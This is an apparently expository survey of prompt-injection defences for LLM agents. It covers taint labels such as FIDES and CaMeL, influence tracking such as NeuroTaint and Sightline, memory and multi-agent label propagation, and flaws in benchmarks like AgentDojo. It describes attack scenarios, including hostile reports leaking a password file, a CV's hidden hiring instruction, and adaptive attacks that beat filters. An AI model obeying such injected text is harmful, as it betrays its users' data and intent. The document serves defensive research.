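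CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo (quoted by Willison), but they say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies. In a comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack but greatly reduced utility. In *AutoDojo*, it was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced utility more than any other defence when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

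### Tasks that become impossible

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails is such a task, and so is using a quarantined model to summarise them for the manager. A task is data-dependent if the agent has to read the data to know what to do, as with "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app".

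If outsiders can write to the TODO list, this task has the same structure as an attack, because in both cases untrusted text determines which action the agent takes. The trusted-action policy forbids this, and it would still block the task if tracking improved, because the labels would correctly show that the action depends on untrusted text. The task differs from an attack in that the user wanted the agent to follow the text, but the labels don't record that.

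A yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list can be enough to complete a task when the planner can name the possible actions in advance. The planner can't do that for "read this file and follow its instructions", which is typical of AgentDojo's banking tasks. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent in this way, compared with 10% in travel and 5% in the workspace environment. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey covering 41 defence papers, finds that most of the defences can't support such tasks either.

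FIDES occasionally completed such a task anyway. In one, the user wanted the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable, but the amounts were trusted and visible. The agent did not read the description. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which broke no rule.

### Asking a person less often

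When a policy blocks a legitimate action, a person can approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of these systems should account for such approvals. Many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected agent that did not need it. Kolluri and colleagues instead propose measuring how many approvals an agent needs across its completed tasks, and what share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each.

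Even a basic label-tracking agent needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo than an agent that has to ask before every consequential action, with no loss of completed tasks. The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls that will follow. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

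Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, that is, to relabel it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This makes sense if the user has read and understood the email, but any hostile sentence the user overlooks is then treated as a trusted instruction. The researchers measured approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each request. Their results therefore show how much effort the design saves, but not how well people judge what they endorse.

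### Removing labels that aren't needed

Over-tainting would also decrease if the program could identify which inputs the model had used. One method, which Costa and colleagues described but did not adopt, looks for a small part of the context that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from that part alone. The new response needs only that part's labels, so the guarantee still holds.

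*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods tested against it, although its lead over one was not statistically significant. No call that carried out an attack passed the integrity policy, but *Sightline* kept the labels for almost all, not all, of the attack-related flows. Joining the labels of everything the model read avoids such misses because it doesn't rely on an estimate.

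### Where the tracking itself has gaps

Labels protect only the data flows that the system tracks. FIDES tracks direct flows of secret data but not the implicit flows Denning described, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls might be able to infer something about a secret that influenced the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a stricter rule would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can also miss secrets that leak through a program's control flow.

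Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. Their computer-checked proof shows that secret or untrusted inputs cannot affect results labelled public or trusted, except through release steps that the programmer writes explicitly. Like most such proofs, it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof ensures that the program enforces its rules, but a person still has to choose rules that are strict enough.

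Confidentiality labels can also stop leaks that involve no injection, such as when an outsider talks an agent into revealing its user's private information. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues place a check outside the agent's model on every tool call that writes or shares data. Across their tests, at most 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. The check uses a language model to compare a proposed message with the protected records, because a paraphrase may contain none of the original words. That model never sees the agent's conversation, so the outsider has less opportunity to influence it.

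### Labels in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables and sends them to a quarantined model. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report might cause the agent to read a password file and publish the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then marks its context as private. The tool for posting public comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment.

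GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, can now label the results it sends to agents. It marks content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent supports these labels experimentally, and only for some of the server's tools. The labels are coarse, since a private repository can easily contain text that an employee copied from the web.

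If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework treats its results as trusted and public by default. An unlabelled email tool would therefore add the attacker's sentence to the context without tainting it. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but every unlabelled tool would then taint the context.

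## Can taint be followed through a language model's reasoning?

FIDES gives everything a model writes the labels of everything the model has read, which is safe but blocks a lot of legitimate work. A more precise tracker would have to determine which emails mattered for a particular tool call. But a language model may reword a text, shorten it to one sentence, or use it only to decide what to do next, so a text can determine a tool call that contains none of its words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and such a cautious rule as the only option for now.

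Influence also differs from evidence, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Taint tracking deals only with influence, and the methods below estimate it in different ways.

### Three routes from a text to an action

NeuroTaint, the system described in *Ghost in the Agent*, appeared in April 2026. Its developers distinguish three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action:

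- In explicit content propagation, the content of the source appears in the action, perhaps in other words. For example, a research agent reads confidential patient details on a web page and later paraphrases them in a memo.
- In implicit control influence, the source affects which action the agent takes, but its content doesn't appear there. Suppose an email claims that company policy requires the assistant to archive everything about Project X. The resulting tool call contains only a list of message numbers.
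- In asynchronous provenance reuse, the agent stores the content and uses it in a later session. For example, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast, and a few days later it copies the figures into a report.

The last kind can overlap with the other two, because stored text may reappear in an action or only influence the decision to take it.

### How NeuroTaint audits a run

NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run, which includes the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and its use of memory. The developer lists which tools are sources, such as web search, and which are sinks, such as sending email. The audit then has three parts.

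NeuroTaint's provenance graph records how untrusted text could have travelled. Each tool call is a node, and each edge carries a taint label, the type of evidence for the connection and a confidence score. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the text. NeuroTaint doesn't raise an alarm on retrieval alone, but waits until the agent uses a sink.

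The similarity test compares the arguments of that sink with every source text that the graph connects to it. It has four stages, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. NeuroTaint adds a random code to each source text and checks whether the code appears in the arguments.
2. It measures how much text the source and the arguments share in the same order. The shared part must make up at least 15% of the shorter text.
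3. It compares their embeddings, which can reveal a paraphrase. The cosine similarity must be at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each one separately, because one hostile paragraph hardly changes the embedding of a long web page.

The random code has to be in the text before the agent reads it, so this stage requires some preparation during the run.

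If the similarity test finds nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the suspect text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint treats the text as an influence on the call. In the archiving example, the message numbers don't resemble the email about company policy, but without that email the assistant would have had no reason to archive anything.

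This is a prediction by another model, not a second run of the agent, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate. NeuroTaint also removes suspect sources one at a time, which can fail when two of them have the same content. If two colleagues both write that a meeting has moved, the agent would still change the calendar if either email were removed, so neither seems to matter. *Sightline* proves that removing single passages fails in this way. When the researchers added two more copies of a passage, the AUROC of a removal test fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did not test NeuroTaint.

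### TaintBench and the comparison with FIDES

NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 open-source agent frameworks. In 200 scenarios, untrusted text is supposed to influence a sink. In the other 200, the agent uses neither a source nor a sink, or it uses both but the source should not influence the sink. The developers ran each scenario five times with agents on GPT-4.1-mini, and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs.

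| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| All flows detected | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Implicit control influence | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Flows across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The audit added 0.25 seconds per unit of execution on average. A counterfactual query used 457 tokens on average, and most flows didn't require one.

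The result for FIDES is suspiciously poor. It flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without, which is about what chance would produce. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given a higher F1, 0.667, and FIDES should flag nearly everything once an agent has read untrusted text. In the basic form of FIDES, an email taints the resulting call even if it only changes the agent's decision, but *Ghost in the Agent* lists this kind of flow among those that FIDES misses.

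FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that the researchers' version of FIDES did not work properly there. The misses across sessions are more plausibly failures of FIDES itself, because a label that exists only during a run disappears when the run ends.

The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES checks an action before it runs and blocks it if untrusted input may have influenced it. NeuroTaint helps an investigator identify which email probably caused an action the agent has already taken. A false alarm from FIDES therefore stops a legitimate task, while one from NeuroTaint only takes up some of the investigator's time.

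The developers built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. They fixed the labels before comparing the systems, which rules out the most obvious bias, but their choice of thresholds may have favored NeuroTaint. For what they call "safe-control policies", they raised the required embedding similarity from 0.60 to 0.95. If these are the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive where any alarm would have been false, so its reported false-positive rate of 8% would be too low.

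NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all fourteen scenarios in which the action was on the same topic as the untrusted text but there was no flow. This would be a problem for the email assistant, since any summary of Project X resembles every email about Project X, including those the assistant didn't use. A second model can remove many such alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but only 8 of the 187 real flows.

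NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead of flows. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu. The large difference between them appears only on TaintBench.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench fell to 0.547. TaintBench labels each scenario by the flow it was designed to produce, so if a stronger agent ignores the hostile text, the benchmark still counts a missed flow. The recall figure therefore can't be used to tell how many of the counted misses were NeuroTaint's mistakes and how many were flows that never occurred.

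### Taint in stored memory

If an agent saves content from an untrusted email without a taint label, it can treat that content as trusted in a later session. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, includes a strict rule to prevent this. Every memory entry gets a permanent label when the agent writes it. A session becomes tainted as soon as the agent reads from an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted entry, and anything the agent saves afterwards is tainted too. A tainted session cannot use tools that send data outside the system.

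The rule guarantees that no email from an attacker can make the agent send data out in a session that has retrieved tainted memory. This applies to all four memory systems in the benchmark, because the software around the agent maintains the labels. But an assistant that reads the inbox every morning would save only tainted notes from then on. Over-tainting, which used to end with the session, would become permanent, and before long almost every session would retrieve a tainted note and lose the ability to send email.

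*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, instead labels each memory item separately, according to the passages that support it. A note on a colleague's holiday dates can then stay trusted even if the agent read a stranger's email in the same session. But the system has to identify the supporting passages correctly. An attacker may write text that obscures where a memory came from, and the system could then label that memory as more trustworthy than it is. The designers accept this risk because a separate list of permitted operations still limits what the agent can do.

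Labels can also get lost when information passes through a trusted tool. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a test of a memory that gives more weight to more trusted sources. The attack always succeeded when false information took on the trust level of the tool that relayed it, and never succeeded when the information kept the label of its original source. However, keeping that label also made the memory give too little weight to correct information from an untrusted channel, which led the assistant to answer wrongly in a small test.

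Summaries cause a similar problem because an agent may condense several texts into a note that doesn't record who wrote what. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the source in each memory record and checking that source again before the agent acts on the record.

### Labels that travel between agents

In a team of agents, text is passed from one agent to another as well as reworded. MAS-Guard compares messages between agents with each agent's charter. In *SafeFlow* (July 2026), Dai, Ying and colleagues proposed attaching labels to the work itself, so that the labels follow it from one agent to the next.

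SafeFlow has seven labels by default. Two mark protected data (sensitive information and credentials), and four mark risky actions: sending data out, running code, using special privileges, and deleting or overwriting data. The remaining label marks text that tries to override the agents' instructions. A run goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and assigns labels to it.
2. A planner divides the task among the agents. Ordinary code copies the labels along every handover, message and rewrite, and adds new ones when an agent retrieves protected data or requests a risky action.
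3. The agents carry out low-risk or reversible actions immediately. SafeFlow holds back irreversible ones, such as sending an email.
4. Once the agents have done their parts, fixed rules examine the whole workflow. They release an action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised.

Suppose one agent reads a file containing a password, another includes the password in a report, and a third tries to email the report to an outsider. The third agent may not recognize that the report contains anything sensitive. But the password still carries its credential label after both handovers, so SafeFlow blocks the email.

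Dai and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, which cover prompt injection, harmful tool use, risky code and harmful web tasks. They compared it with three other defences.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| AutoDefense | 45.7% |
| AegisLLM | 30.0% |
| GuardAgent | 27.5% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% |

The agents completed 90.6% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow, compared with about 95% without a defence. The false-positive rate rose from about 1.4% to 5.9%. On harmful workflows, SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds, a delay that is acceptable for a report but slow for a chat.

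The figures for AegisLLM are unreliable. Dai and colleagues also split each benchmark into attacks visible to a single agent and attacks that emerge only across several agents. AegisLLM's attack success rate is higher in both groups than in the benchmark as a whole, which is impossible if the groups cover all the attacks. The figures for SafeFlow and GuardAgent don't have this problem.

Passing the labels between agents substantially reduces successful attacks. When only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. A more detailed set of 14 labels lowered the attack success rate to 8.9% but raised the false-positive rate to 7.4%.

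Some attacks on SafeFlow still succeed because a language model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs what each agent knew. SafeFlow describes its design as conditionally deterministic, meaning that the rules always reach the same decision from the same records, but the records can vary between runs. If the model doesn't recognise that a file contains a password, the rules have no credential label to act on. Attacks designed to hide the evidence that SafeFlow relies on had an average success rate of 22.7%. FIDES, by contrast, doesn't depend on a model for its labels.

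### What an estimate gives up

If the sources are labeled correctly, a strict rule protects against every text an attacker could write. An estimate of influence can be very accurate on average and still fail on some of those texts. Attempts to measure influence inside the model show why such failures are hard to avoid.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits how much a passage influences a model's output. The method makes small changes to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and calculates how much the output would reveal about those changes. In one example, a hiring assistant reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the remaining text. A developer could block the recommendation because most of the influence comes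 from text that the applicant wrote. Measuring each passage's influence is much more specific than marking the whole context as untrusted.

A computer-checked proof shows that GIF does not underestimate influence, but it covers only small changes around the actual input. A text can determine an answer even when small changes to it have no effect. Suppose that a model answers "yes" with probability

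P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)),

where u depends on an email. At u = 1, the model is practically certain to say yes, and the slope of the curve is only about 0.00000004. A local measure would therefore find almost no influence. But at u = −1, the model is practically certain to say no, so the email decides the answer. *Sightline* contains a proof based on this kind of case. In its tests on the fifth of outputs where the models were most confident, the better version of GIF had an AUROC of only 0.63–0.75.

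Agents often make confident decisions because they have to choose one tool or answer yes or no. *Sightline*'s own method avoids the problem by using attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so the researchers trained a small classifier to detect whether the passage was used. On the same confident outputs, the method's AUROC was 0.91–0.96.

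The researchers then set the classifier's threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of the real influences. With a limit of 1%, the classifier removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels in calls from open-source programs. With a limit of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call and can use an open model to analyse a closed model's calls.

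*Sightline*'s guarantee holds only on average, for cases that resemble those used to set the threshold, but attackers can keep rewording a text until it falls among the 1% or 5% that the tracker misses. The integrity policy stopped every attack call on AgentDojo, but there were only 34, so the true share that gets through could be as high as 8%. Those attacks were also not designed to fool the tracker.

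Estimated labels are therefore most useful where a mistake is easy to undo. An email assistant could use them when it drafts replies or sorts messages, and apply the strict rule before it sends anything. The user would still have to approve some harmless emails, but far fewer drafting and sorting steps.

### Keeping the guarantee by answering again

The method that Costa and colleagues described but did not adopt, which generates a response again from part of the context, does not rely on the estimate for safety. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed it. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The system then takes these steps:

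1. The model answers from both pages. Because one of them is untrusted, so is the answer.
2. The system removes the untrusted page and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the trusted page alone.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the model writes a new one from the trusted page.
4. The system discards the original answer and returns the new one with a trusted label.

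Step 2 measures perplexity, (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n), where pᵢ is the model's probability for the i-th token of the original answer. A lower value means the answer is more predictable. The untrusted page counts as unnecessary if removing it raises the perplexity by no more than a limit λ, which was 0.2 in the test with agents. For example, if the perplexity rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the system can drop the page.

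Even if the estimate is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it, the new answer comes only from the trusted page. A bad estimate can therefore make the answer less useful, for instance by leaving out a fact found only on the untrusted page, but it can't put the attacker's text into a trusted answer.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 conversations with an agent, in 20 of which the untrusted source was unnecessary. It improved the label in 17 of those 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the model which sources it had used worked in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the larger one. On a harder set of questions about news articles, the small model improved the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, but in about 23% of those improvements it had dropped an article that the original answer needed.

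With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method needs one comparison and one new answer. With many labels, such as a different set of permitted readers for each document, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents in the worst case. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from improving the label, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

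The method works only if the remaining messages are enough to answer the request. Suppose Alex's agent has read Priya's preview of the sales figures and now has to answer Marco. If Marco had asked only about lunch, the agent could write the reply again without Priya's email and send it to him. The method would not help with the Project X summary, because every email body in that inbox is untrusted and the assistant would have nothing left to summarise.

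## What do a firewall's test scores show?

Many guardrail scores, including those for LlamaFirewall, the Sanitizer, FIDES and CaMeL, come from the AgentDojo benchmark. A score of 0% means that none of the benchmark's attacks worked. Other attacks may still work, and often have when researchers tried them.

### Four common tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran their Minimizer and Sanitizer on four public benchmarks, and also examined three of the benchmarks for faults.

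| Benchmark | What the agent does | When an attack counts as successful | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attack cases) | Office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with simulated tools | The attacker's goal appears in the simulated environment, such as a sent email | Measured with and without attacks |
| Agent Security Bench (400 cases) | Two-step tasks with fixed tool results | The agent calls a tool that belongs to the attacker | Judged by which tools the agent called |
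| InjecAgent | Responds to a prepared tool result that contains an attack | The agent harms the user or gives away private data | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | Customer-service conversations | The agent gives away private data | Measured with and without attacks |

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) pairs each user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, so many of its cases repeat the same goal. The first version had 629 cases but only 27 goals, and testers often use one standard wording for all of them. A filter that recognises this wording can pass hundreds of cases.

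AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check the environment after a run and determine whether an attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. But checks written in code can be too strict. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on exact matches, which can miss an attack that achieves its purpose in a slightly different way.

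### Faults in the benchmarks

Some AgentDojo attacks made the user's task impossible. In one case, the attacker's text replaced the items and amounts on a bill the agent had to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Other tasks had overly strict checks. When the agent had to send a colleague a summary, the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed.

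After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, GPT-4o with no defence completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. They describe this gain of 11 percentage points as an improvement of more than 18%, which is the relative increase. The attack success rate stayed at 34%.

Part of this correction changes the definition of utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues had required the agent to finish the user's task with no harmful side effects. With the new checks, an agent that finishes the task and also does something for the attacker can still count as useful, so the score is now a weaker measure of safety.

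The correction also makes the Sanitizer look less helpful. In its main test on the original benchmark, it raised utility under attack considerably. On the corrected version, with a different standard attack, the Sanitizer still stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed 72.6% of tasks, about as many as without it.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. The agent chooses tools for each step, but the benchmark added the attacker's tools even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any call to one as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate with no defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The Sanitizer had cut the rate to 16% on the original version, which is higher than the rate for an unprotected agent on the corrected one.

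The utility score on Agent Security Bench was also easy to game. It depended only on whether the agent had called the right tools, in any order, so a Llama model got a perfect score by calling every available tool at each step.

InjecAgent has no utility score, so a defence can look good on it even if it keeps the agent from completing its tasks. One conventional injection detector cut the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 8.3% to 3.1%. On τ-bench, the same detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks, compared with 52% without the detector. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench to evaluate security, and instead use the corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

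### Attacks designed for the defence

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected text, has an attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo, as do the Sanitizer and CaMeL. The benchmark therefore cannot show which of the three is the most secure. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks.

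Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two defences on the Slack tasks with both existing and stronger attacks. The stronger attacks raised the attack success rate from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor and from 0% to 30% against the Sanitizer. The researchers designed the Sanitizer and chose the attacks, so the comparison may favour it. But the test did separate two defences that had looked almost equal under existing attacks.

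Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. On some of the scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Even a good automated test can therefore underestimate what a determined person would achieve.

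Newer evaluations mostly confirm this. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) added 183 attacks to three usefulness benchmarks built by other researchers, then refined the attacks against each defence. None of the eight defences was both secure and useful. These are the results for five configurations on AppWorld, a set of personal-assistant tasks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Utility with no attack |
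|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | Finds and deletes injected text | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 0.0% | 33.7% |

Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, is one of the simplest defences, yet it did about as well as DRIFT and better than PromptArmor. The percentages fit a total of 48 attacks, so sandwiching and DRIFT differ by only one attack. An attack counted as successful once the agent requested the harmful tool call, even if the call never ran.

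CaMeL's attack success rate was 0%, but the researchers had difficulty delivering their attacks to it, which may have lowered the rate. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate was again 0%, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues counted an instruction from someone with a legitimate role in the task as an attack only if it exceeded that person's authority. A supplier may set the amount on its own invoice, so a changed amount there is not a prompt injection, even if the supplier is dishonest. A job applicant may describe their skills in a CV, but an instruction telling the recruiter's agent to hire them is an attack. A benchmark without this rule would mix false information with injections, and its success rates would not be comparable.

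Defences that restrict the agent's actions have held up better than filters. In *AutoDojo*, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against two filters, from 0% to 28% for PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter. The rate rose only to 6.4% against DRIFT, and it was 7.7% against Progent, which checks each tool call against rules on what the agent may do.

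*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Progent, which cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The study used a small model and only one hand-written adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

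Test scores also depend on the agent's model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that their best automated attack succeeded in 45% of attempts against a small open model but only about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks optimised on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. A developer therefore can't assume that a published score applies to an agent with a different model.

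### A perfect score that did not carry over

A guardrail can lose a perfect score even when nobody adapts an attack to it. Quincozes and colleagues built one example, a cascade of fixed rules and a language model that they call a hybrid guard. It protected an agent with three tools, for reading files, analysing web addresses and processing tables.

The firewall's perfect score in 228 attack runs came from only 19 attacks, each run twice with each of six language models. The firewall also left all 48 harmless runs intact.

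For the second test, with the code frozen, the researchers made three new variants of each of 14 attack types and added 20 harmless cases that a filter might easily mistake for attacks, such as reports that quote an injection. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Guard | Attacks used in development | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 15.8% | 54.76% |
| Language model on every case | 53.1% | 50.6% |
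| Hybrid | 0% | 54.76% |

The hybrid guard failed on 23 of the 42 new attacks, the same 23 that the fixed rules failed on. None of the new cases matched the patterns that make the router call the language model, so the second layer was never used in any of the 744 runs.

The researchers had written the rules and the router's patterns alongside the first 19 attacks, and both did far worse on new ones. The language model worked from a general prompt and did about equally badly on both sets, although the second test used only four of the six models. Its average combines success rates that ranged from 38% to 62% depending on the model, and 32 of the 42 attacks got through at least once.

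More repetitions of the first test would not have revealed the problem. If the 228 runs had been independent, zero successes would have meant a true success rate below about 1.3%, with 95% confidence. Counting only the 19 different attacks raises that limit to about 15%. Both limits apply only if future attacks resemble the ones already tested, and the success rate on new attacks was far higher than either.

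### Rare attacks and false alarms

A smaller share of a guardrail's alarms are real in ordinary use than in a benchmark, because attacks are far rarer. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless tool calls, the false-positive rate Anthropic measured for auto mode. Suppose also that one call in 10,000 is an attack. A million calls then contain 100 attacks. The filter catches 90 of them and raises about 4,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

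In general, if π is the share of calls that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same filter gives very different results depending on π.

| Share of calls that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% |

Almost all of the filter's alarms would be false in actual use, even though almost all would be real in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless calls. A person reviewing the alarms would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

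Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even with 100% recall, that share would be only 2.4% when one call in 10,000 is an attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless calls. To show a rate that low, a tester would need to run more than 33,000 harmless calls without a false alarm. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so even a guardrail that disrupted none of them in a test without attacks could have a true disruption rate of 3%.

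False alarms also add up for the individual user. The 55% chance of a wrongful block in 200 calls, calculated earlier for auto mode, assumes that errors are independent. But an unusual project might trigger the same false alarm repeatedly while other projects trigger none. Fewer runs would then be affected, but the average would still be 0.8 wrongful blocks per run.

### What to ask about a score

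The most useful figure is the attack success rate without the guardrail. In *AutoDojo*, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an unprotected agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a guardrail that does nothing would show an attack success rate close to zero with that agent.

The meaning of a test score also depends on how many different attacks the testers used and whether the developers had seen them while building the guardrail. Many runs may come from only a few attacks, as in the hybrid-guard study. The harmless cases need checking too, because they may differ from the attacks in some irrelevant way. In the CoSafe test of conversation monitors, for example, the number of turns alone was enough to tell harmless cases from attacks.

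An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a test with coding agents, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. Some of the test scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so the rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for a hundred.

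Researchers may also count attempts differently. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% per attempt against GPT-5, and 30% within four attempts. At 5% per attempt, four attempts can succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of success or of an attempt.

A firewall's score can also depend on what the users in the test asked the agent to do. *AutoDojo* sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. Against GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, 17.3% of adaptive attacks succeeded when the user had specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% succeeded when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would therefore make PIGuard look much more secure than one made up of vague requests.

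Utility and attack success rate should be measured in the same runs, or at least in the same setup, with the same model and threshold. Otherwise a developer could report security from a strict setting and utility from a lenient one. For a system with several layers, the report should also state how often each layer ran.

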